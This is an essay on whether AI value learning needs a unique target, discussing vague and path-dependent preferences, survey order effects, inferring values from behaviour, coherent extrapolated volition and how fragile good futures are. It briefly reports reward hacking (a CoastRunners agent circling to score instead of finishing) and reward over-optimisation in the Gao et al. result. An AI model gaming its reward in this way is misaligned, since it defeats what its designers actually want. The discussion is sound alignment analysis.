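# Does value learning need a unique target? Plural, vague and path-dependent preferences

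## What value learning aims at, and why the target may not be unique

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system infers what people value from evidence such as their choices or their answers to questions, and acts on what it infers. It is appealing because goals that programmers write by hand can go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a learning system that never finished the course in the game CoastRunners because it had found a way to score highly by crashing round in circles. If people cannot write down everything they care about, a machine may be able to learn it from them.

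The most ambitious form of value learning is to learn a utility function from human behaviour and have a machine maximise it. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that a system that imitates people can at best match them, whereas one that has learned what they want could get them more of it than they would get for themselves.

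In the usual picture of value learning, a person's true values are a function, V, and the machine learns an approximation, U. More evidence should bring U closer to V, and the danger comes from whatever difference remains.

V's exact numbers do not have to be unique, because doubling them all, or adding ten to each, changes no decision. Any such rescaling counts as the same function. But the picture does need V to be complete, which means that for any two outcomes, V ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Real preferences may not do that. *Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018), which is also the source of several distinctions below, points out that preferences, unlike utility functions, need not order everything.

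### Plural, underdefined and path-dependent

There are at least three ways V can fail to be a unique target, meaning a single correct set of values that a learning system could find or miss.

People may have plural values, meaning several values that do not all reduce to one. Suppose a nurse is offered a better post in another city while her father is ill. She cares firmly about both her work and her father, but she may have no exchange rate between them. One of Armstrong's examples is a person who enjoys food and wants to be thin. A commenter replied that there is nothing messy about this, since both desires can be terms in one utility function. That is right if the person has settled how much each term weighs. If she hasn't, she has not chosen among the many utility functions that contain both terms.

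Underdefined preferences settle some comparisons and leave others open, however much anyone knows about the person. A man looking for a flat is sure that he wants a quiet one. But he has never thought about whether he would rather live by a river or a park, and he will prefer whichever the estate agent describes more favourably. Armstrong expects new technologies to create many such gaps, because old values do not cover the new cases. He also sees no sharp line between underdefined values and conflicting ones, since a gap becomes a conflict as two half-formed leanings grow stronger.

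The same commenter blamed limited foresight rather than the values themselves, arguing that someone who could live for a while in two worlds, one where she chose A and one where she chose B, would come back with a much firmer preference. That must sometimes be true, and in those cases the gap is ignorance that more evidence would close. But living by a river for some years also changes what a person likes, so someone who tries the river and then the park may reach a different verdict than if he had tried the park first.

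Preferences are path-dependent if they would have turned out differently had experiences, questions or arguments come in a different order. A woman whose parents gave her a cello at seven may be unable, at forty, to imagine a good life without music. If they had signed her up for a swimming club instead, she might feel that way about the sea. Her preferences at forty could be firm, complete and not at all vague, even though their content depends on an accident of her upbringing.

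This is a problem even for a learner with no practical limits. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the machine unlimited computing power and data, and lets it put a person into any simulated situation, with invented memories, and watch what happens. A reader objected that a person with different memories is a different person with different values, so the experiment changes the values it is meant to measure. The author replied that the machine could start from the person as she is now, with her real memories, but conceded that anyone who takes the objection seriously has a good reason to think the search for *the* true utility function is doomed. Starting from her present self avoids the problem of invented memories, but leaves open how her values will change from then on.

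### The two questions about journalists

Survey research offers some evidence of how unsettled ordinary opinions can be. Armstrong's main example, in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, is an American survey from about 1950. Respondents said whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they see it, and whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. Some heard the question about Communist reporters first, and others heard the one about American reporters first.

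*Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), which discusses mathematical models of judgment, gives the wording and the same two figures for Communist reporters. Both accounts are second-hand, and the survey date they give, 1950, may be the year of publication rather than of the interviews. In 1980, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked a national sample nearly identical questions, and *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) reports the counts. The 1980 percentages below are calculated from those counts. They follow the question order in Smith's text, which the column labels in his table reverse.

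| Share saying yes | Communist question first | American question first |
|---|---|---|
| 1950: admit Communist reporters | 36% | 73% |
| 1950: Russia should admit American reporters | 66% | 90% |
| 1980: admit Communist reporters | 57% | 76% |
| 1980: Russia should admit American reporters | 66% | 83% |

If the two groups in 1950 were alike before the interview, at least 37% of people would have answered the question about Communist reporters differently had the order of the questions been reversed. The order also affects the trend over time. Support for admitting Communist reporters rose by 21 points in thirty years among people asked that question first, but by 3 points among people asked it second.

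Armstrong thinks most respondents had soft versions of two values, press freedom and national loyalty, and that the opening question brought one to mind more than the other. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer was the real one. Smith offers a slightly different explanation, in which the first answer brings a norm of fair treatment into play and people then try to keep the second answer in line with it. On whether Russia should admit American reporters, he found an order effect only among people who would refuse Communist reporters. Of these people, 22% said yes when the question about Communist reporters came first, and 40% said yes when the question about American reporters came first.

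Smith's account could support the belief in a unique V. On his account, people hold a firm value, fairness, but the opening question fails to bring it to mind, so their considered answer is the one they give with both questions in view. But opening both doors and closing both are each fair, so fairness doesn't determine which they choose, and the order of the questions nudges them towards one or the other. Smith proposed a design that would help here, in which interviewers ask both questions and later ask both again in varied orders. If people's second-round answers converged whatever the order, that would be some evidence for a unique V.

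Armstrong's case would be stronger if the people whose answers shifted most were those with the weakest opinions. Smith looked for this pattern in two other sets of questions. One set included six statements expressing alienation, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed with exactly three of the six, the share with great confidence in major companies was 23 points lower when the statements came first. Among those who agreed with all six, it was 6 points lower. Smith suspected that the middle group included many people with no fixed view. But when he checked whether that group was less educated or less involved, the only support he found was a higher share of non-voters in the middle group on the other set, about government spending. He called the idea plausible but unproven, and still rated it no higher than plausible in a later chapter, *Thoughts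 on the Nature of Context Effects*.

The journalist questions are also an extreme case. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) reports shifts of only 7 and 8 points for a pair of poll questions about Bill Clinton and Al Gore. Kalton and Schuman's 1982 review, *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, noted that researchers had often found no order effect, even between closely related questions. And a reply given to an interviewer in a few seconds is weak evidence about what someone would think after a month's reflection. The surveys still make it hard to believe that people already have an answer to every comparison, as the usual picture of V requires, though they don't show that human values are unsettled throughout.

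### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine could not infer a person's values from her behavior alone, even if those values were perfectly definite.

Their set-up gives the machine a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1 and plays the role of the utility function. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The person's behaviour is p applied to R, written p(R), and the machine has to recover both parts from that behaviour alone.

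Take a woman who carries an umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on dry ones. On the natural account she wants to stay dry and to travel light, and she is competent at getting what she wants. Now reverse both parts. Give her the reward −R, so that she longs to be soaked when it rains and burdened when it doesn't, and give her a planner −p that does everything wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Feed it the reversed reward and the two minus signs cancel:

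−p(−R) = p(R)

A woman who hates rain and plans competently carries an umbrella on the same mornings, all her life, as a woman who loves rain and plans hopelessly. The same behaviour also fits a woman who wants nothing and has a planner that produces umbrella-carrying whatever the reward. The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward.

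The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest account that fits the data, as a scientist normally would, does not help. The paper measures an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the natural account of the umbrella into the reversed one takes only two sign changes, so the two programs are almost the same length and simplicity cannot decide between them. The empty account is even simpler by this measure, because a program that already stores the behaviour needs almost nothing more to construct it. A realistic account is long because it has to record the person's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A machine that favours short accounts will therefore tend to reject it.

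The result about reversed signs is proved, assuming a programming language in which such operations are short (a contrived language can make any account look simple). The claim that the realistic account is longer than the empty ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the intricacy of known biases and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

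Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine a person's values. We also need an assumption about how her wants connect with her actions, which the paper calls a normative assumption because observation cannot provide it. A common one treats people as noisily rational: they make mistakes at random, but the better an action is for them, the more often they choose it. This rules out the hopeless rain-lover, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. For example, a gambler who chases his losses every week will seem to enjoy losing.

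A reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed another assumption, that people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. The machine would ask them about that and learn the rest from the lives they would choose. The essay's author thought this assumption was better than most but might still be false, because people say they don't want to be manipulated, and some of them might be better off letting the machine argue with them. The reader agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. Another reader doubted that looking inside the brain would remove the problem, because someone must still decide how to interpret the data.

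The theorem does not show that people have no values. It assumes that the woman has a reward function, and it would hold even if that function were perfectly precise. People also constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that humans share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They see "no reason for despair" and point to a then-new method that starts by assuming noisy rationality and adjusts to fit an agent with systematic faults.

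The result bears indirectly on uniqueness, because choosing an assumption is itself a judgment, and people judge differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Question order can also shift people's assessments of their own values. If two assumptions are equally defensible and yield different values, the learner has two targets. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong considers whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values. He responds by asking whether we want it to, and adds that we will probably decide that when sober.

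### Existing, finding and needing to hit

People who discuss a person's "true values" tend to conflate three questions: whether a unique target exists, whether a machine could find it, and whether the machine must hit it for the outcome to be good.

The journalist survey and the cello example concern whether a unique target exists. So does most of Großmann's argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026). He denies that human values define a unique and static target, because people's values conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of the AI systems that are supposed to follow them. The umbrella example concerns how to find the target. Großmann rightly treats that as a separate difficulty, which would remain even if everyone's values were fixed and in harmony.

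None of this evidence shows whether value learning has to hit its target. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author suggested that missing the true utility function might matter very little, because the machine's actions would be only slightly worse than the best ones. Goodhart's law is the main reason to doubt this. Strongly optimising a proxy for what is wanted tends to make the two diverge. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which increasing optimisation of a learned reward first improved results, as measured by the standard the reward was a proxy for, and then made them worse.

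But Goodhart's law is about a proxy for something, and if no unique V exists, it is less clear what U would be drifting away from. Armstrong, who did much to put V in doubt, later argued that many different ways of filling the gaps would be good enough. Conversely, someone could believe that V exists, that no machine will ever find it, and that anything short of it would be a catastrophe.

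## The view that one right set of values must be found

The most demanding position on value learning makes two claims. The first is that there is a right set of values for a machine to learn. The second is that a powerful machine that learns almost the right set will still fail to achieve most of what it could have. Neither claim implies the other, and the writers who argue best for this position mostly defend one claim and are cautious about the other.

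### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to define the target is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, wrongly guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred asks for his "decision" and what he would ask for if he knew the diamond's location his "volition".

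Here a single fact separates the decision from the volition. To learn what people would want a powerful machine to do with the world, the machine would have to model each living person and predict what that person would want after several changes. The person would know more, think faster (which also covers thinking longer and better), and be more the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". Their views develop in company, so a Fred who had reflected alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what he might become.

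CEV also takes account of meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have and how to interpret and combine them. The machine would count only the desires that people would want it to count, and it would rewrite or replace the procedure if extrapolated humanity preferred another. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure for finding out what people would want in its place.

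Yudkowsky expected the extrapolations to be untidy. A person's volition may be unpredictable, which he calls spread. For example, they might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It may also contradict itself, which he calls muddle, as when the person would turn down a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Finally, it may be very distant, meaning hard to explain to the person as they are today.

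People's volitions may also conflict with each other, and Yudkowsky does not settle this by majority vote. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. He imagines an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant successors will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. The machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that account, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has yet to make, the machine keeps the options open and waits. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it shuts down safely instead of guessing. (Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the starting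 procedure, since a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove by compromise.)

CEV therefore presupposes less convergence than its name suggests, since people need to agree only on enough to give the machine something to do. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the machine act only to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about much else. A later section discusses whether reflection would in fact bring people closer to agreement.

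Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures might lead to different end states, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with that as long as each is a good place to live. He even accepts that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change which end state humanity gets.

Yudkowsky needs the outcomes of extrapolation to be good, and CEV does not guarantee this. He describes a case in which 80% of extrapolated humanity is selfish and votes to let anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He refuses to forbid this in advance because a programmer who adds rules to get the right result is choosing on humanity's behalf. He also expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. His possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who sees the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the project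 off. But the judge would have today's values, and Yudkowsky points out that Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from parts of American life in 2000. The judge might therefore veto moral progress because it horrifies him, or approve a disaster because he has learned to distrust his horror.

### If the target is a moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, what people would want after reflection is at best evidence about the right values. Suppose it is true that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's, but humanity would never come to care about pigs however long it reflected. CEV could then work exactly as designed and still produce a world the realist considers a catastrophe.

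The history of moral error makes realism attractive, because it is natural to call past societies mistaken, and a mistake needs something to be mistaken about. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, note that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims did not find these obviously wrong. But Yudkowsky can also call those societies mistaken. He wants the machine to discover which normal practices of today will one day look as wrong as slavery does now, and on his account the slaveholder is wrong by standards he would accept if he knew more and were more the man he wished to be. The abolition of slavery also doesn't show that moral progress leads to only one set of values, since many different sets would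 rule slavery out.

Yudkowsky thought that CEV would find a moral truth if some argument for it would persuade any human who heard it with an open mind, because extrapolated humans would hear that argument and be persuaded. He doubted that such an argument exists. CEV would not find a moral truth that left people unmoved.

The orthogonality thesis, formulated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, says that an artificial agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent of each other. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* defends a narrower version, which holds that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible and that people who could build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals. If that is right, a machine intelligent enough to find the moral truth might not follow it. It might know that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel,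 so a moral realist would still have to give it the right goals.

Realism doesn't establish a unique target either. It might be a moral truth that neither a life devoted to music nor a life devoted to medicine is better than the other, and that they aren't exactly equal. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill set such cases aside by considering only moral views that can rank any two prospects. They call this "a very substantive assumption" in a note and say that further work should investigate it.

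### A future that lacks only boredom

The other half of the position is that values that are almost right can still lead to a very bad outcome. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that cares about almost everything people care about but lacks boredom, the human dislike of repetition. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. The mind sees nothing wrong with this, because repetition doesn't make the experience any less valuable to it.

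Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind needs exploration only as a means to its goals. A man who wants nothing but the best noodles in the city will try a number of places. Once the chance of finding a better one no longer justifies the trouble, he will eat at the same counter for the rest of his life. In Yudkowsky's view, evolution gave humans a desire for a steady supply of new things for their own sake, and most possible minds would lack it.

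Other omissions would do similar damage. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about what they refer to, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be.

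The essay states its conclusion briefly, and Yudkowsky says the full defence relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts. The essay's own evidence consists of thought experiments, and how convincing they are depends on what the reader values. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters, and that a billion blissful moments are worth a billion times as much as one, may think nothing is missing from the endless replay.

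Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share and whose lives he could not understand, rather than a future that suits present tastes. He says such a civilisation would be a success. On his view, good futures are therefore very varied, but they make up a tiny share of the possible ones.

In all his examples, the machine leaves a value out entirely. A machine can also include every value but get the weights wrong. One that cared slightly less about novelty than people do might give them slightly more routine lives rather than an endless replay. A machine that settled the question about Communist reporters either way could still care about press freedom, national loyalty and fairness. *Value is Fragile* gives little reason to fear this kind of arbitrariness, unless the machine pursues its goals in a way that turns a small difference in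 weight into total neglect of a value.

### Measuring how good a future is

Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the worry to societies that avoid every obvious disaster, become very rich and give people most of what they want for themselves. They need a scale to measure how far short such societies might fall.

Near-term extinction with no morally valuable successor has a value of 0. A best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

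The percentages get their meaning from gambles. To value a future F, find the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The gamble is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so the value of F is also p. If a guaranteed future is as good as a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, and nothing special happens at the halfway mark.

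Calling a future less than mostly great is therefore a strong claim. A gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so anyone who values a future at less than 0.5 must think the gamble is better than a guarantee of that future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that we should hope for the gamble, but that choosing it might still be wrong because there may be strong moral reasons against taking large risks with other people's lives.

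They test the scale on what they call a common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. People can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

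To judge how much of the best feasible value this future has, MacAskill and finm (2025) compare a guarantee of it with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They do this in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, their summary of the essay (finm is Moorhouse's user name). They say their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but argue that these intuitions are mistaken. In the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious to them, and that it seems bizarre to prefer a very slim chance of eutopia to a guarantee of something extraordinarily good.

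### What could be wrong with a common-sense utopia

Their case begins with flaws that the inhabitants might never notice, one of which concerns the number of people. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, it is the sum of how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some positive level. Suppose one future has a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 90 each, and another has ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each. The totals are 9 trillion and 20 trillion, so the larger population is better on the total view. With a critical level of 5, the scores are 8.5 trillion and minus 30 trillion, so the larger population is worse than the smaller one, and worse than having no people at all.

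Digital minds may come to vastly outnumber biological ones. If people own them like software, digital minds may live far worse lives than they could have had, even if they don't suffer. If they get full rights, including the vote, their fast-growing population might soon control society, which would be a terrible loss if something particular to human values matters.

Views about wellbeing could also be mistaken. Some philosophers say that only the quality of a person's experience matters, some that getting what one wants matters, and some that knowledge, friendship and beauty matter in their own right. Today these views mostly have the same practical implications, because money, health and education usually improve wellbeing on all of them. But an advanced civilisation could fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss and have no autonomy, friends or knowledge. If only experience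 matters, this future could be close to ideal, and a civilisation of striving, affectionate, learned people would be a huge waste of resources. If friendship and knowledge matter too, the future of happiness machines may be almost worthless.

Whoever first reaches other star systems might also keep them permanently, and some environmentalists would regard any settlement as a catastrophe. A liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. The first generation able to lock in the values that steer the future, so that nobody could later revise them, might do so before thinking very hard. People might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Asking them whether they were happy with their world would then reveal little about how good it was.

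Moorhouse and MacAskill describe these as mistakes, and headings such as "misguided attitudes to wellbeing" suggest that there is a right answer. They add that they do not mean to say what the right answers are, and that there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views. Someone who doubts that there is a unique target can accept nearly all their examples but describe them differently. Such a person could say that the future of happiness machines would be close to the best on one defensible valuation and close to worthless on another, and that the two might differ without anyone being mistaken.

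### Multiplying and adding

One flaw could greatly reduce the value of a future if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it may be, and illustrate this with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 increases the product to 0.64.

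Mild shortfalls also accumulate. The table shows what happens with ten factors when a perfect future scores 1 on all of them.

| Scores on the ten factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

A future that scores 0.9 on every factor is less than mostly great. An overall score of 0.5 requires about 0.93 on every factor, and an overall score of 0.9 requires about 0.99.

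Forethought's essay also treats the scores as random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely and each factor independent of the rest. The average product of N factors is then 1 divided by 2 to the power N. According to Forethought, with five factors the average future is worth about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth only about 0.48. The essay defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64. A mostly-great future must be worth at least half of that, and only about 0.6% of futures in the model are.

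That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that reasons well about digital minds will probably also reason better about population and wellbeing.

Multiplying the values of different goods makes sense when each good is worth little without the others. Total wellbeing is the number of people times their average wellbeing, so if either is close to zero, the total is too. Consciousness may work the same way, if discoveries and friendships are worthless when nobody experiences them. If goods have value separately, it makes sense to add them instead. Losing football, for example, doesn't make music any worse. If ten such goods count equally and one disappears, the world keeps 90% of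 its value.

Many goods probably fall between these extremes. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. That one problem causes a large loss, but far from a total one, and a factor that can at most halve value behaves very differently from one that can reduce it to nothing. Their other example is personal wealth, which people mostly want as a means to other things, so it is weak evidence about how things that are good in themselves combine.

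Leaving out a good can do harm even when goods are added together. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a utility function that is a sum of 245 parts, one for each human drive, and programmers who give a machine rough copies of the first ten. The machine might then restrict people's liberty to keep them from harm, because liberty is not among the ten. Neglecting a good in a sum loses only that good's contribution, but a machine that sacrifices the missing goods to raise the ones it has can still make the total very low.

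The published criticism concentrates on the product model. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to restrict the factors to values from 0 to 1, because we could easily produce futures that are worse than nothing. The objection is right about the model, and allowing negative scores would not fix it, since the product of two negative scores is positive. The objection applies less to the rest of the essay, where Moorhouse and MacAskill do give the worst futures negative values.

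The same critic thinks that the argument, if sound, proves more than MacAskill admits. With hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth around 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one (about 66 factors would be enough in the random model), so work on improving the future could be astronomically more important than work on survival. A reader of the authors' summary reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If many factors multiply, fixing one leaves the others wrong and the future still nearly worthless, so effort does more good in worlds where value is less fragile. One of the authors replied that this is right for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that some actions might improve all the factors together.

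### What a narrow target would mean

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a psychological reason why a great future seems within reach. People tend to imagine that one more improvement would make their lives nearly ideal, and once they have it they want something else. This gives some reason to distrust our first impression of the common-sense utopia, but as much reason to distrust the complaints of people who have got used to living there. Their more systematic argument is that most plausible ways of valuing the future make great outcomes rare. That argument depends on how value grows with resources, and a later section examines it.

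In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the contributors to the series warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value would be barren or hollow. That is a fair warning, but someone who calls the common-sense utopia wonderful and values it at 0.0001 of the best feasible future must still prefer a 1 in 5,000 chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise. Readers who cannot accept that preference have a reason to reject the valuation, even if the arguments for it look good.

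People may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, if there is one right set of values, a civilisation that cared about finding it might succeed.

If several sets of values are equally defensible, and few possible futures are great by the standards of each, a civilisation could fully realise one set and still produce a future that is close to worthless by the others, as the two populations illustrate. How serious this is depends on how much the sets have in common, and especially on whether they include different goods or only weigh the same goods differently.

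## The view that many sets of values are good enough

Two defensible sets of values may contain the same goods but weigh them differently. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks a machine could act on either set and produce a good future. If he is right, a value learner may not need to find a unique target.

### Preferences and pleasure

Armstrong's example, in *Very different, very adequate outcomes* (2019), is a machine that promotes two things. One is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, measured by a utility function Up. The other is her pleasure, measured by Uh. The machine maximises a weighted sum:

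U(q) = q × Up + (1 − q) × Uh

The number q, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weight on preferences. Suppose a woman longs to row across the Atlantic, though she would be wet, sore and frightened for two months. With q at 95%, the machine helps her go, since it overrides a preference only to prevent enormous misery. With q at 5%, it keeps her happy on shore and grants the wishes that would reduce her happiness only slightly.

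Over the whole future of the universe, these two settings would lead to very different worlds. Armstrong thinks both worlds would be acceptable, along with everything between them. He expects that people would have a favourite value of q, but that few would risk the survival of the universe to change it within that range. He calls such outcomes adequate, meaning that they may differ enormously but all avoid disaster and are clearly better than what a machine would produce by maximising a random utility function. The second condition is easy to meet, because a random function would probably have no place for people. The first matters more, and Armstrong supports it mostly with the intuition that few people would take that risk.

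Armstrong expects trouble near the ends of the scale. At 0, people are happy but the machine ignores everything they want, so they no longer matter as agents. At 1, they get whatever they choose but might always be miserable. One reader asked how anyone could call the satisfaction of their own preferences a disaster. Armstrong replied that he meant preference in a crude sense, in which anything a person chooses or agrees to is fine. He added that some people with depression are miserable and still unwilling to change. Another reader thought pleasure needed no term of its own, because it is only a rough description of some of our preferences, but agreed that people would find many different futures valuable.

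The choice of q matters only where preferences and pleasure conflict. If a harmless pill could make the rower blissful in a storm, the machine could satisfy her preferences and also give her pleasure.

The percentages also mean nothing until someone sets the two scales. Uh would describe the woman's pleasure just as well if every value were doubled, but at q = 50% the doubling would have the same effect as lowering q to 33%. If Uh were a thousand times larger, a q of 95% would have the same effect as a q of about 2%, well outside Armstrong's safe range. When a reader raised this, Armstrong suggested asking people to compare the intensity of their preferences with the intensity of their enjoyments. He said the method need not be especially good, as long as it gives "non-crazy results".

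Even a natural-looking scale can lead to bad results. Suppose Uh runs from 0 for the worst possible agony to 1 for the greatest possible pleasure. A reader pointed out that people can suffer far more severely than they can enjoy themselves, so most of the scale would measure degrees of agony. Mild gloom might then score 0.97 and contentment 0.99. At q = 50%, the machine would make someone permanently gloomy for any gain above 0.02 on the preference scale. The reader thought the likely result was "constant low-grade hedonic unhappiness", which is better than many futures but still not very good.

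### A loss equal to a 50% risk of extinction

One reader asked why 5% should be safe if 0 is a disaster. If moving q from 1 to 5% halves Up, and Up turns out to be the correct utility function, then the move is as bad as a 50% risk of extinction, by the reasoning about gambles that Moorhouse and MacAskill use. The reader doubted that anyone should call this result adequate.

Armstrong replied that he found it hard to make sense of Up being "correct". People have a bit of Up and a bit of Uh, and no value of q is the true one. We can judge a value of q only by our other preferences, which are underdefined too.

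Armstrong admitted that his argument was vague and tried to improve it. People seem to mind losing something they value much more than they enjoy gaining it. Maximising one preference also tends to push others to extreme values. He concluded that a mixture in which every preference has some influence on the future represents people better than any single preference. One of the extremes might still be correct under a formal theory, but accepting that theory would mean rejecting the preferences that people actually have, and he saw no reason to follow it. He conceded that this does little to help choose between 5% and 1%.

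His reply answers the claim that the machine has made a mistake but doesn't show that the loss is small. Someone whose settled view is close to q = 1 can think a future at 5% is half as good as the one she wanted, without believing that her view is true for everyone. She should still accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to get the future she wanted. The reply also depends on being sure that no value of q is correct. On the reader's figures, someone who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that Up is the correct function should consider the move to 5% as bad as a 5% risk of extinction, even if the move does no harm in the other nine cases.

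Neither of them established whether Up would fall by half. That depends on how quickly returns diminish for each value, and a later section calculates what each receives at a given q.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

The example takes Up and Uh as given. Armstrong's research agenda, published the same year, is a plan for constructing a utility function from one person's preferences at one time. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), which introduces a podcast interview about the agenda, describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. People provide the assumptions and the procedure, and the AI does most of the inferring. Armstrong gave this route at least a 10% chance of making safe AI possible,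 and a 95% chance of producing some ideas useful to other approaches.

He starts with what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within a person's mental model of a situation, between versions of that situation that differ in one respect. For example, a man walking home prefers the lit street to the dark alley because he might be mugged in the alley, and he isn't thinking about any other difference between the routes. Each partial preference has a weight representing how strongly the person feels it.

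Armstrong avoids the umbrella problem by looking for preferences in people's thoughts. A woman who hates rain and a woman who loves it have different thoughts even if they carry umbrellas on the same days. But someone still has to decide that these mental comparisons count as preferences. Armstrong accepts that this is a normative assumption and that nothing forces us to make it.

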